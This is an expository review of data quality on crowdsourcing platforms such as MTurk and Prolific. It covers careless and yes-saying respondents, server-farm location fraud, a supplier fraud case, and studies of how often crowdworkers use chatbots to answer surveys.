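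The figures from Douglas and colleagues look far worse mainly because their standard was strict. On Prolific, at least 98% of participants passed each of the five attention checks, yet only 68% counted as high-quality. Three other criteria account for most of the loss. About 10% shared a location with another participant, 10% finished in under three minutes, and 14% did not rate their own data as good. If these failures were independent, they alone would leave about 70%. Two honest people in one household can share a location, so the 32% who did not count as high-quality were not all careless. On MTurk, only 53% had a unique location, which more likely reflects false locations or multiple accounts than inattention.

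MTurk still yields worse data than Prolific and CloudResearch. Douglas and colleagues asked participants twice, 21 questions apart, whether the government should invest in green energy. The two answers correlated at 0.87 on Prolific and CloudResearch but 0.54 on MTurk. Douglas and colleagues had no ties to the platforms and took no money from them. An earlier comparison, published in 2021 by Peer and colleagues, came from a team that included Prolific's chief executive and reported that Prolific had the best data. CloudResearch objected that Peer's team had switched off many of its quality filters, and the team republished the work with a second study that used the filters.

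The 95% failure rate that Esch and colleagues found on MTurk is extreme enough to need other support. The average score on the inattention scale was 20.8, close to the 22 that purely random clicking would produce. Answers also became less consistent, as measured by Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people answer related questions consistently and close to 0 when their answers are unrelated. For a short scale on how much people enjoy thinking, alpha on MTurk fell from 0.93 in January 2021 to 0.07 in February 2024. Among the 22 MTurk respondents who passed the inattention scale in 2024, it was 0.84.

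The same MTurk respondents did not answer every question at random, however. About 77% of the whole sample failed the inattention scale but passed at least two of three attention checks. Esch and colleagues suggest that the respondents had learned to recognise the usual checks. The MTurk respondents also scored better on short reasoning puzzles than the Qualtrics and Pollfish samples, averaging 1.83 correct out of three. They may have made an effort only where an answer could be wrong, or looked up the solutions, or used a chatbot. Workers who try only on questions with a right answer will neglect questions about their values, which have none.

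### Why the estimates differ so much

Counting any failed check as carelessness gives a much higher rate than counting only repeated failures. Suppose attentive people slip on 3% of checks. In a survey with five checks, about 14% of them will fail at least one, but fewer than 1% will fail two or more. A researcher who excludes people for a single failure would therefore classify about 14% of an attentive group as careless. In their 2021 data, Esch and colleagues allowed one failure in three checks. They excluded almost nobody from MTurk, Prolific or Pollfish's own survey tool, but between a fifth and a quarter of respondents from Qualtrics and from Pollfish's channel for outside surveys.

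Longer surveys raise the rate of careless responding because people tire and pay less attention towards the end, and because each extra check is another chance to fail. A study that counts anyone who was careless on at least one page will find a much higher rate than one that counts only people who were careless throughout. Carelessness varies by degree, and *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data* (Ward and Meade, 2023) offers recommendations for different levels of screening.

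Recruitment rules also affect how much careless responding a study finds. Douglas and colleagues admitted only MTurk workers with at least 100 completed surveys and an approval rating of 95%, while Esch and colleagues required only that workers live in the United States. Platforms also remove bad respondents before or after a survey, sometimes without telling the researcher whom they removed. A platform's data quality can change within a few years, as it did on MTurk between 2021 and 2024.

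Newer figures may measure something other than carelessness. A 2026 comparison of platforms by Zhang and colleagues counts failures on tests designed to expose AI agents, so its rates can't be treated as a continuation of those from earlier studies.

Researchers who collect human reference data on a screened panel such as Prolific can reasonably start by assuming that a few per cent of respondents are careless throughout the survey and that more are inattentive for part of it. No assumption about the rate is safe for unscreened MTurk data from 2024 or later. Researchers would have to show that those answers contain information before comparing a model with them.

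### Random answers, straight lines and yes-saying

Two surveys with the same share of careless respondents can be wrong in different ways, depending on how those respondents answer. People who answer at random spread their answers over all the options. Straight-liners choose the same position on the screen for every question, and yes-sayers choose the positive answer wherever it appears.

Suppose 10% of attentive people would answer yes to a question, and 6% of the sample is careless. If the careless people answer at random, the survey result is 12.4% yes. If they all answer yes, the result is 15.4%, and if they all answer no, it is 9.4%. On a question that divides attentive people equally, random answers leave the result at 50%, but yes-saying raises it to 53%. Random answering therefore distorts the average most when attentive people largely agree. On rating scales, it pulls averages towards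 the midpoint. Bowling and colleagues give the example of job satisfaction. Most people like their jobs, so careless answers make workers look less satisfied than they are.

Pew found that bogus respondents tended to answer positively. Among them, 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of the 2010 health care law, a signature policy of his predecessor. The survey had seven questions that allowed a positive answer, about politicians and policies with very different supporters. On the crowdsourcing platform, 4% of respondents answered all seven positively, compared with 1% to 3% in the opt-in panels and less than 0.5% in the address-recruited ones. Pew shuffled the order of the answers in a follow-up experiment, which confirmed that these people were choosing approval on purpose and not just clicking the first option.

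Some respondents who answered yes probably thought they were reviewing a product or wanted to please the sponsor. Yes is also the answer most likely to qualify a person for a paid survey. According to the Association for Psychological Science, CloudResearch co-founder Leib Litman and colleagues likewise found that problem respondents on MTurk said yes more often than no.

Removing bogus respondents affected some of Pew's results more than others. It lowered the share who said the country was heading in the right direction by four percentage points on the crowdsourcing platform and two in each opt-in panel. Results for party affiliation, a question with no obviously positive answer, hardly changed.

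Yes-saying can also put people in the wrong demographic group. When Pew Research Center used a yes/no question to ask whether respondents were Hispanic, about 30% of bogus respondents said they were, compared with 10% of the whole sample. Pew reported in 2026 that bogus respondents also tend to claim to be young. In its 2023 test of survey accuracy, errors in opt-in samples were on average nearly twice as large for young and Hispanic adults as for the whole population. A benchmark that compares a model with the values of different groups could therefore be least accurate for young and Hispanic adults.

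In a moral survey, yes-sayers make people look stricter than they are if the question is whether an act is wrong, and more permissive if the question is whether it is acceptable. Asking half the sample each version would expose the problem, because attentive people should give roughly opposite answers to the two versions, while yes-sayers will agree with whichever one they get.

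## Server farms, false locations and scripted bots

Carelessness is only one possible cause of nonsensical or contradictory answers. In the summer of 2018, researchers who found large numbers of bad answers in their MTurk data could not tell whether careless Americans, people in other countries or software had produced them.

### The summer of 2018

On 7 August 2018 Max Hui Bai, a graduate student at the University of Minnesota, asked a Facebook group of psychologists whether anyone else had noticed a drop in data quality. Many had. According to The Monkey Cage, scholars around the world described contradictory answers, nonsense in text boxes and strange results from well-established experiments. TurkPrime (2018), now called CloudResearch, reported that someone suggested "maybe a machine?" in the third reply in the thread.

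Researchers soon noticed that many of the bad answers shared map coordinates. The survey software placed them in Niagara Square in Buffalo, New York, at a lake in Kansas and in a forest in Venezuela. Many of the text answers were just "GOOD STUDY" or "NICE". The answers looked automated, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Researchers Investigate Problems With MTurk Data* told members that the repeated coordinates indicated possible bots.

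Ryan (2018), in *Data contamination on MTurk*, examined 1,097 responses to an experiment on political advertising that he and Yanna Krupnikov had run that July. Nearly 70 had the same coordinates in Buffalo. Of these respondents, 47 gave their age as 30, and 46 of those 47 said they were men. All 47 went through a timed sorting test too fast for their scores to be usable, compared with about 10% of people with unique coordinates.

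One respondent mentioned that the fictional candidate had resigned his position, a detail that appeared only in a version of the material this respondent never saw. Ryan inferred that a single person or program was behind several accounts. Some responses with identical text arrived at the same time, which suggested software. But completion times varied widely, some answers drew on details from the video, and guesses about the candidate's party were consistent with guesses about his ideology. Ryan concluded that people were producing the answers with help from software, and that at least 9.4% of the responses were fraudulent.

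He has strong evidence against a fully automatic script but weaker evidence that software was used, because several people copying from shared notes could also submit identical text at the same time.

### From coordinates to data centres

Survey software usually estimates a respondent's location by looking up their IP address in a database. Prolific's *Bots and data quality on crowdsourcing platforms* notes that the resulting coordinates are accurate only to the city level, so two strangers in the same town can seem to be in the same spot. In Ryan's data, many of the people whose coordinates appeared exactly twice looked genuine.

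Sean Dennis, Brian Goodson and Chris Pearson looked instead at which companies provided the IP addresses. They expected household names such as Verizon and AT&T but, according to an account from the University of Kentucky, found "Joe's Data Center" and "ColoCrossing", which turned out to be server farms. In *Online Worker Fraud and Evolving Threats to the Integrity of MTurk Data* (2018), they explained that workers were using virtual private servers, which are rented computers in a data centre that a customer operates from somewhere else. A website receives the data centre's address, not the customer's, which is why so many accounts could appear to be in one square in Buffalo.

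TurkPrime initially described the problem as small. Across more than 100,000 studies on its platform, repeated coordinates had typically accounted for between under 1% and 2.5% of submissions, though the share had been rising since March 2018. Removing a few suspicious locations lowered July's share to 1.7%. But counting repeats misses people who use less popular data centres. In a survey from that August, political scientists later found that 23% of the people using data-centre servers had coordinates nobody else shared, and that they failed quality checks as often as the other server users.

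### People or programs?

In *After the Bot Scare*, Moss and Litman describe testing the bot hypothesis at CloudResearch. They had linked about 60 of the repeated locations to server farms, and they searched the company's records for workers who had submitted more than 80% of their tasks from those places. They found 560, emailed them and received just over 140 responses. For comparison, they recruited 100 workers with the usual approval ratings while blocking server farms and repeated locations.

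To catch scripts, they used a CAPTCHA, a test that is easy for people and hard for programs, and a honeypot, a hidden answer box that only a form-filling program would complete. Everyone in both groups passed both. The groups differed much more on language. In the comparison group 96% passed a short English vocabulary test, which most of the server-farm users failed. When Moss and Litman showed a picture of an aubergine, 95% of the comparison group called it an eggplant, as Americans do, while 89% of the server-farm users called it a brinjal, the Indian English word. (An academic paper describing what appears to be the same test puts that share at only a little over half.)

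Moss and Litman also included the trolley dilemma. They asked some respondents whether they would save five people from a runaway trolley by switching it to a track where it would kill one person. They asked others whether they would push a man in front of it to save the five. The comparison group gave the usual answers, choosing to flip the switch but not to push the man. Server-farm users mostly chose to save the five in both versions.

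Over 80% of them agreed to flip the switch, so their answers were not random. They may have misunderstood the version that involves pushing the man, or they may have tended to say yes. Either way, a researcher who counted them as Americans would conclude that Americans see less difference between switching and pushing than they really do.

On a personality questionnaire, more than half of the server-farm users answered no more consistently than someone clicking at random. They also took nearly twice as long as the comparison group. Slow reading in a second language or doing several tasks at once would explain the extra time, but a script written to earn money quickly would not normally take that long.

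The experiment makes it hard to believe that simple scripts caused most of the trouble. But its recruitment may have favoured humans, because a script is unlikely to reply to an email invitation. It also doesn't rule out people who pass a CAPTCHA themselves and leave other parts of a survey to software. CloudResearch sells tools that block server farms, and it later wrote that its team had favoured the human explanation before running the experiment.

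Academic researchers also found few signs of bots. In a survey of about 600 people in August 2018, six respondents reached the CAPTCHA but did not complete it, and five of them were using a server. In a larger survey that September, nobody dropped out at the CAPTCHA.

### How much of the data was suspect

Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020), who linked the fraud to Venezuela's collapsing currency, also checked how long it had been going on. In *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, they looked up the IP addresses of nearly 25,000 respondents to 38 MTurk surveys from 2013 to 2018. All the surveys were for people in the United States, so they classed respondents as fraudulent if a commercial database, IP Hub, showed that their address was foreign or probably belonged to a virtual private server. About 20% of respondents met this definition in the summer and autumn of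 2018, but the share had already exceeded 15% in April 2015, three years before the scare.

Americans might take a survey through a private server to protect their privacy, or from a foreign IP address because they are on holiday abroad. To find out how often the explanation was this innocent, Kennedy and colleagues gave 576 workers quality checks, such as asking for their birth year early on and their age at the end, or asking them to pick their own town from a list. Among respondents with ordinary American IP addresses, 3% failed at least one check, compared with 24% of server users and 32% of people with an undisguised foreign address.

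The server users' political answers are better evidence of who they were. Party and ideology correlated at 0.86 among respondents with ordinary addresses, because American liberals are mostly Democrats and conservatives mostly Republicans. The correlation was 0.45 among server users, almost the same as among people with foreign addresses. It should have been much closer to 0.86 if most server users had been Americans protecting their privacy. Server users also spent an average of 135 seconds on four questions about American politics, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary respondents, and still got fewer right. Kennedy and colleagues suspect that the server users were looking up the answers.

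Ahler, Roush and Sood (2021), in *The micro-task market for lemons*, estimated that about a quarter of MTurk responses were untrustworthy. They surveyed 2,000 workers who were supposed to be in the United States in August 2018, and ran two more surveys in 2020. In the 2018 survey, 11% of respondents had evaded the location rules or used several devices from one IP address, and 16% had a blacklisted IP address. About 6% seemed to be trolling (giving joke answers) or satisficing (doing the minimum). The groups overlapped, so the total was about 25%.

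| | August 2018 | June 2020 | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,000 | 1,503 | 409 |
| Minimum approval rating | 95% | None | 95% |
| Suspicious address | About 20% | 12% | 10% |
| Suspected trolling or satisficing | 6% | 30% | 21% |
| Either problem | 25% | 38% | 27% |
| Either problem, a day-first date or no date | Not asked | Nearly 50% | 35% |

The August 2018 and July 2020 surveys are the fairest to compare because both required a 95% approval rating. Suspicious IP addresses fell by half from the first to the second. Amazon's new measures probably helped: in 2019 it had begun asking American workers for official identification, monitoring networks and devices, and shutting down sites that traded in accounts. But suspected trolling more than tripled, so the overall share of untrustworthy answers hardly changed.

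The trolling figure needs some caution because the test behind it is good evidence of false answers but can't separate jokers from people who say yes to everything. Ahler and colleagues asked respondents about their sleep, whether they had an artificial limb or impaired sight or hearing, and whether they or their close relatives belonged to a gang. They counted anyone who gave two or more unusual answers as a suspected troll. By July 2020 about 20% claimed to have an artificial limb, which is plainly false for most of them. Some may have been joking, and over 14% admitted that they usually answered surveys that way. But someone who says yes to everything would also claim the limb and the gang membership.

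The last row of the table covers a question that asked for today's date. Americans write the month first, but 17% of respondents in July 2020 wrote the day first, as most people elsewhere do. Some were probably abroad, but others may have been immigrants who had kept the habit, so Ahler and colleagues treat the resulting 35% as an upper bound.

On other platforms they could check only addresses. About 2% were suspicious in surveys that used Lucid in 2019 and 2020. In 2015 the share was about 4% at the survey firm SSI, now called Dynata, and about 18% on MTurk. Lucid's low figure does not measure how many of its respondents were careless or joking.

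### What address checks catch and miss

The result of an IP address check depends on the database used. Kennedy and colleagues ran the same 576 responses through three databases. IP Hub and AbuseIPDB, both of which identify servers, agreed on 97% of cases. IPVOID, the source of the blacklist that Ahler and colleagues used, agreed with IP Hub on only 88.5%. IPVOID lists addresses linked to spam and viruses as well as addresses that disguise a location. In another survey by Kennedy and colleagues, IPVOID blocked some ordinary home connections and missed some hosting companies. The 16% blacklisted in August 2018 therefore probably included some honest Americans and left out some people who were hiding their location.

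Even the better database is only moderately good at finding low-quality answers. In Kennedy and colleagues' survey, 39 of the 576 respondents failed at least one quality check, and the published percentages imply that the database flagged 25 of them as having fraudulent addresses, a sensitivity of 64%. It also flagged 71 people who had passed every check, a false-positive rate of 13%.

Many of those 71 people may still be the wrong respondents for data on human values, because they may not live in the United States. A researcher who wants opinions from people anywhere in the world could reasonably keep their answers and correct the country recorded for them.

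Checking IP addresses before a survey starts saves researchers and workers time. Kennedy and colleagues did this in October 2018, after warning workers to switch off any private server. Of the 406 people who tried to enter, they blocked 67 for using a server and 18 for having a foreign address, about 21% in all. Nobody used the appeal process, although one person complained of being an American citizen abroad. The lack of appeals suggests that few workers were wrongly blocked, but some honest workers may have moved on to another task instead of appealing. The check would have missed people who disguised their location by other means, though Kennedy and colleagues describe those methods as far more laborious.

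Screening by reputation can also fail. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (2025) notes that some fraudulent workers buy established MTurk accounts, which come with approval ratings that someone else earned.

Researchers who can't collect IP addresses, for example because of European data protection law, can ask questions that only a local is likely to answer in the expected way. Ahler and colleagues suggest checking how respondents write the date, or asking people who claim to be British to name a picture of a lift. Such questions are easy to add, but they penalise immigrants, who belong in any sample of a country's residents. A day-first date in a US survey therefore justifies checking the response more closely, but is weak grounds for deleting it.

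### The 2.6% claim and the reply

In *Too Good to Be True* (Webb and Tangney, 2022), Webb ran a mental-health survey on MTurk and judged that at best 14 of 529 participants (2.6%) had given valid data. The article describes those 14 as "human beings", which implies that the others were not. Many readers took the figure as an estimate for MTurk as a whole.

Cuskley and Sulik (2024) replied that the number mostly reflects how the researchers designed the study and did the counting. The table lists the reasons for exclusion and Cuskley and Sulik's objections.

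| Reason for exclusion | People | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Not eligible | 193 | These people never took part |
| Failed a quiz on the consent form | 136 | The failure rate of 40% is normal, since 25% to 45% of people miss parts of consent forms in person |
| Did not complete the survey | 60 | It took up to 50 minutes, when about 20 is a reasonable maximum online |
| Failed attention checks | 16 | About 10% failed, compared with 14% to 18% of motivated or monitored people in person |
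| Completion time | 47 | Total time is a poor guide, because people may open a survey long before they start it |
| Odd answers to open-ended questions | 77 | There is no agreed way to judge them, and many young adults do expect to marry or buy a car |

The counts add up to all 529 people even though 14 were judged valid, so they can't all be separate exclusions. More importantly, 373 people were ineligible, failed the consent quiz or abandoned the survey. Leaving them out raises the valid share from 2.6% (14 of 529) to 9% (14 of 156).

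That is still very low. Cuskley and Sulik blame the survey's length, its pay of roughly $6 for up to 50 minutes, and its requirement that participants write 20 sentences about themselves, which could bore or annoy them. They also note that the study had no location filter, so some participants may have struggled with English. These explanations are plausible, but neither pair of researchers tested who had written the strange answers. Webb and Tangney showed that most of their data was unusable for their purpose, but not that bots had produced it.

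Cuskley and Sulik cite research suggesting that about 60% of workers on unfiltered MTurk give acceptable data. They compare recruiting there to hiring the first people who answer a classified advertisement, and argue that researchers are responsible for vetting whom they recruit. The advice is sound, but MTurk is still unreliable if about two in five unfiltered workers give unacceptable data. The estimate also predates a February 2024 sample in which Esch and colleagues found that 95% of MTurk respondents failed an inattention scale. Webb and Tangney's figure was a bad estimate for MTurk in 2022, but by 2024 an unscreened sample could be nearly as poor as the one they reported.

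Jaffe and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent argument for the human explanation in *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*. They ran four studies over five years on several platforms, including MTurk and Lucid, and concluded that most data-quality problems could be tied to fraudulent users outside the United States. This evidence is much broader than CloudResearch's single experiment in 2018, but some of the researchers work for CloudResearch, so the same commercial interest applies.

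Tracing bad answers to people abroad does not show how those people produced them, since a worker can enter a survey by hand and use software for part of it. Results covering five years may also hide a recent change, and researchers who compared platforms in 2026 found response profiles on MTurk that fit scripted bots. But the evidence from 2018 to 2020 clearly points to people as the main source of bad data in those years. Checks on location and language would have caught many of them, but a CAPTCHA would have kept out very few.

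### Fraud by survey suppliers

People who sell survey data can also profit from false answers. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Hampshire announced an indictment of eight people over an alleged international scheme to bill clients $10 million for fraudulent market survey data. The indictment concerned two market research companies, Op4G in New Hampshire and Slice in Illinois. Each defendant faced one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud.

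Research Live's *Eight charged with survey fraud in US* reports that, according to the indictment, the scheme began in 2014 when three senior leaders at Op4G decided to increase the company's revenue. Daily Research News Online's *Eight Charged in US Court with $10m Survey Fraud* (2025) describes bogus responses billed over a decade.

Frank Hayden, one of the three leaders, later pleaded guilty, prosecutors announced in *Illinois Man Pleads Guilty for Role in International Fraudulent Market Survey Conspiracy*. Ryan Stoudt of Texas also pleaded guilty, and the announcement of his plea, *Third Man Pleads Guilty for Role in $10 Million International Fraudulent Market Survey Conspiracy*, describes a scheme to sell fabricated survey data. The pleas confirm that the fraud took place, but an indictment alone does not prove the other defendants guilty.

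The case shows a weakness in relying on suppliers to vet respondents. A dishonest supplier can sell thousands of false answers and controls the records a client would use to check them, whereas a dishonest worker gains a dollar or two per survey and risks losing an account. The risk is greatest in marketplaces, where a researcher may not know which company recruited a respondent. Researchers can ask for the source of each respondent, run their own address and quality checks, and compare results from two unrelated suppliers. If the two suppliers' respondents answer the same questions very differently, researchers have good reason to investigate before treating either set of answers as a human reference.

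## How often crowdworkers use language models

Workers who read every question and are honest about where they live can still submit text written by a chatbot. Researchers began trying to measure this within months of ChatGPT's release. Their estimates vary from about 1% to over 80%, mainly because the researchers counted different things on different platforms.

### The 2023 summarising experiment

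Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) published an early estimate, which researchers still cite, in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around 1 June 2023 they paid MTurk workers $1 to condense a medical research abstract into a summary of about 100 words. They chose this task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. It also came from an older study of how information gets lost in retelling, so they already had summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed. After removing two duplicates, they had 46 summaries from 44 workers.

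General-purpose detectors did badly on this kind of text. GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only six of ten summaries the researchers had made with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore trained their own classifier on the older human summaries and 320 new ones from ChatGPT. It correctly classified 99% of test examples that were left out of the training.

The classifier gives each summary a probability of being model-written, and the researchers had to choose a cutoff. With a cutoff of 50%, it labelled 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as model-written, and with a cutoff of 98%, it labelled 15 (33%). The published range of 33–46% reflects the choice of cutoff, not the uncertainty from having so few summaries. Together, the confidence intervals for the two figures span 20% to 61%.

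Records of typing and pasting provided a separate check. Five summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the classifier works, because one that wrongly flagged 40% of human summaries would still label all five as human about 8% of the time. Workers had pasted something into the other 41 summaries, often parts of the abstract. In 13 of those, the longest passage taken from the abstract was less than a tenth of its length, and the classifier labelled 10 of the 13 as model-written. The pasted text in those summaries must have come from somewhere else, most likely a chatbot.

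The estimate is credible for this task. It is close to the roughly 30% that Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, one of whom worked for Prolific, found on that platform in July 2023 (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). But the task was chosen because chatbots do it easily, so the estimate is a poor guide to how often people use them in surveys that mostly involve clicking on a scale.

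### What workers say

In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of the workers surveyed said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. The sample was around 800 Prolific users, according to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), an article from Stanford's business school. About a quarter said they used models sometimes, and fewer than 10% said they did so very frequently. The researchers had promised workers that admitting use would not affect their eligibility for future studies.

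The most common reason participants gave for using a language model was that they needed help expressing their thoughts. Many also said they used one when the instructions were unclear. Those who never used one tended to say that doing so would be cheating or would harm the research. Men, newer Prolific users, graduates, Republicans and Black participants were more likely to report using AI, so model-written answers could distort comparisons between groups.

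In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang and colleagues compared responses from three surveys that predated ChatGPT with text from language models. People wrote more concretely and with more emotion, and they used more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. The models' answers were more positive and more like one another, especially when a sensitive question concerned a social group. If enough survey answers came from language models, the population would look kinder and more united than it is.

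That comparison used text the researchers had generated, whereas a worker may edit a model's answer or ask it only to tidy a draft. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) examined answers from actual participants in a survey about drones and privacy, inferring AI use mostly from copy-and-paste records. On a question about how drone operators should handle people's data, suspected AI answers had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the rest. The suspected AI answers were also more similar to one another in meaning. However, 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from MTurk, while 145 of the other 153 participants came from Prolific, so some of these differences may be due to the platform rather than AI use.

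Workers do not always admit using AI. In the Prolific summarising experiments, 31 workers either finished implausibly fast or pasted in traces of ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 admitted using it. Xu and Malkin flagged five people on Prolific, and none admitted using AI. Surveys of workers therefore probably understate how many have used a model.

### What lay behind the 45%

In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) coined the term "LLM pollution" for the involvement of language models in online tasks meant to measure human responses. The term covers workers who get help from a model with wording or ideas, software agents that complete a whole study, and people who change their own behaviour because they suspect that others are using AI. Someone in this last group might add typing errors to look human,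 or stop trying because "everyone is cheating". The paper gives no estimate of how often this happens.

The paper became known for reporting, in its opening pages, "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions" in the team's own studies. A box later in the paper explains that the 45% were participants in a pilot study on Prolific who copied text, pasted text or did both on a page with an open-ended question. Some of their answers were plainly model-written, such as abstract summaries of all the earlier instructions, but the paper doesn't report how many. CADE's news item *Study finds AI-generated responses flooding research platforms* said that nearly half of respondents "copied and pasted answers", although the pilot also counted people who only copied something.

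Workers can copy and paste for innocent reasons, such as looking up a word or moving a draft from another program. Even in the summarising task on Prolific, when workers had copied text, the classifier labelled only 55% of their summaries as model-written. The 45% is therefore best read as a rough upper limit for that pilot.

In the main study, Rilla and colleagues blocked pasting, recorded attempts and added tests for bots. Only 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste. About 1.6% wrote "hazelnut", a word hidden in white text that software reading the page would detect but a person would not see. The new measures may have put some people off using AI, so the lower figures don't rule out that most of the pilot's 45% had used it. The figures may also be too low, because several participants who passed the checks gave identical nonsensical answers.

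### Donated chat histories

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched workers' ChatGPT histories with their Prolific records to see what they typed into the chatbot while doing a study. This is a better method than those used for earlier estimates, which relied on workers' own reports, the wording of answers, or records of typing and pasting. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, for example, uses typing and pasting records from three 2025 Prolific studies.

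The researchers started with 767 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories to an unrelated study in early 2026. That summer they invited the same people to upload the file in which Prolific lists all their past submissions. Of the 425 who did, 408 had usable records, covering 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

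Each Prolific record gives a start and finish time. The researchers kept submissions that lasted no more than two hours and fell between the worker's first and last ChatGPT messages. Workers sent at least one ChatGPT message during 12,564 submissions, or 1.76% of the total.

Many of those messages had nothing to do with the study. To sort them, the researchers gave the conversations and the study's title to another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A submission counted as assisted if ChatGPT had supplied or materially added content that could answer part of the study. Correcting the grammar of a worker's own answer did not count. The lead author coded 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand, and 88 of those codes matched the model's.

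By this definition, 7,100 submissions (1.00%) were assisted, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.72% to 1.32%. The rate of visible ChatGPT use would have been only 1.76% even if every overlapping conversation had been about the study, so mistakes by the sorting model can't have hidden a much higher rate.

Of the workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their submissions. The 68% is less certain than the 1%, because the average worker had about 1,750 submissions and one misclassified conversation is enough to count a worker as a user.

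The 21 workers with the most ChatGPT-assisted submissions, 5% of the sample, accounted for 64% of all such submissions, or more than 200 each. Without them, the overall rate would have been 0.40%. The published figures imply that even these 21 used ChatGPT on about 5% to 7% of their submissions. They used it selectively, and workers in general used it more on longer and better-paid tasks.

Workers also tended to use ChatGPT briefly. In 40% of assisted submissions, they had a single exchange with it. In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29% of the time spent on the study. This suggests that workers asked for help with particular questions rather than handing over the whole survey.

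The rate of assistance showed no clear trend over the three years, even as chatbots spread. Workers who generally used ChatGPT more were more likely to use it on studies, but those who completed more studies per day were not. That counts against the idea that people who treat surveys as a full-time job are the main source of the problem.

Fear of losing pay doesn't explain why assistance was so rare. Requesters approved 99.6% of assisted submissions and 99.7% of unassisted ones. Among the assisted submissions with a payment decision, 60 were for tasks whose visible instructions explicitly banned AI, and requesters paid for all of them. In the earlier payoff model, a shortcut stops being worthwhile only when requesters reject about 13% of the submissions that use it.

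A more likely explanation is that a chatbot saves little time on most surveys. Clicking on a scale takes a second or two, which is faster than copying the question, waiting for a reply and transferring it. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues found that some workers also avoid chatbots because they think using them would be wrong.

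### Who donated, and what the histories miss

People who donate their chat histories may differ from those who don't. In the original study, 2,884 people met the requirements, but only 767 completed it and donated their ChatGPT history. A worker who often pasted surveys into ChatGPT would have had good reason to refuse. Sehgal and colleagues could compare people only at the next stage, when donors were asked for their Prolific records. Those who uploaded the records and those who did not had almost identical levels of ChatGPT use. This suggests that refusals at that stage introduced little bias, but it doesn't show whether the people who withheld their ChatGPT history used it more.

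A few workers account for most of the language model use, so a sample that misses some of them can underestimate the overall rate. If the sample had included another 21 workers like the heaviest users, the rate would have been about 1.5% instead of 1%. The sample would need to have missed many more heavy users for the true rate to be near 10%.

A bigger gap is that the researchers did not collect histories from other AI services, such as Gemini or Claude, though about 76% of the donors used at least one of them more than once a month. If ChatGPT accounted for only half of the help that workers got from AI, the true rate would be up to 2%. Deleted chats would presumably be missing too.

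The sample is also biased in the opposite direction, because everyone in it used ChatGPT at least weekly. In a follow-up survey, about 63% of ordinary Prolific participants used it that often, and the rest probably use it less on studies. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether the 1% is too high or too low for Prolific as a whole.

They also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers not selected for AI use. Of those asked directly, 11% said they had used an AI tool to help complete a study. Most of the 2,500 instead took part in a list experiment, which hides each person's answer. These workers saw lists of statements about their recent work and reported only how many were true. Some lists also included the statement about using AI. If the average count were 1.30 without that statement and 1.44 with it, about 14% of workers would have used AI. The actual estimate was also 14%,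 not clearly different from the 11% who said so directly.

Both survey figures look too low compared with the chat histories. If weekly ChatGPT users in the general sample were as likely as the donors to have used it on a study, at least 43% of that sample would have done so (0.63 × 0.68). Some respondents may have forgotten a single use among hundreds of submissions, or not thought of it as help. Others may not have trusted the promise to keep their answers secret. The survey also had too few newcomers to Prolific, who were more likely to report AI use in Zhang and colleagues' sample. That may partly explain why the earlier survey found 34%.

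### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Platform and task | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, June 2023 | MTurk, summarising abstracts | Summaries a classifier labelled as model-written | 33–46% |
| Zhang and colleagues, published in 2025 | Prolific, open-ended survey questions | Workers who said they had used a model | 34% |
| Rilla and colleagues, 2025 pilot | Prolific, a page with an open-ended question | Participants who copied or pasted | 45% |
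| Xu and Malkin, summer 2025 | A five-minute survey with open-ended questions | Participants flagged by pasting or their own admission | Prolific 8%, MTurk 84% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, July 2026 survey | Prolific, any study | Workers who said they had used AI | 11–14% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, histories from 2022 to 2026 | Prolific, any study | Weekly ChatGPT users with at least one assisted submission | 68% |
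| Sehgal and colleagues, same histories | Prolific, any study | Submissions in which ChatGPT helped with an answer | 1% |

Much of the disagreement disappears when workers and submissions are counted separately. In a hypothetical pool of 100 workers who have each made 500 submissions, 35 have never used AI on a study, 60 have used it for three submissions each, and five have used it for 64 each. This means 65% of the workers have used AI, but only 500 of the 50,000 submissions, or 1%, were assisted, and five workers made 64% of those. A researcher who recruits all 100 workers for an ordinary survey should expect about one assisted submission.

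The share of workers who have ever used AI also rises with experience, even if their habits stay the same. If each submission has an independent 1% chance of being AI-assisted, the chance that a worker has used AI at least once in n submissions is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after 100 submissions and almost 100% after 1,750. The share who have ever used AI is therefore a poor guide to how much of a particular dataset is AI-assisted.

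The type of task matters just as much. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 submissions in the example are for writing tasks, and workers use AI on 30% of them. That accounts for 300 of the 500 assisted submissions. The other 200 are spread over 49,000 submissions, a rate of 0.4%. So workers could use AI 30% of the time when summarising abstracts and 1% of the time in Prolific research overall.

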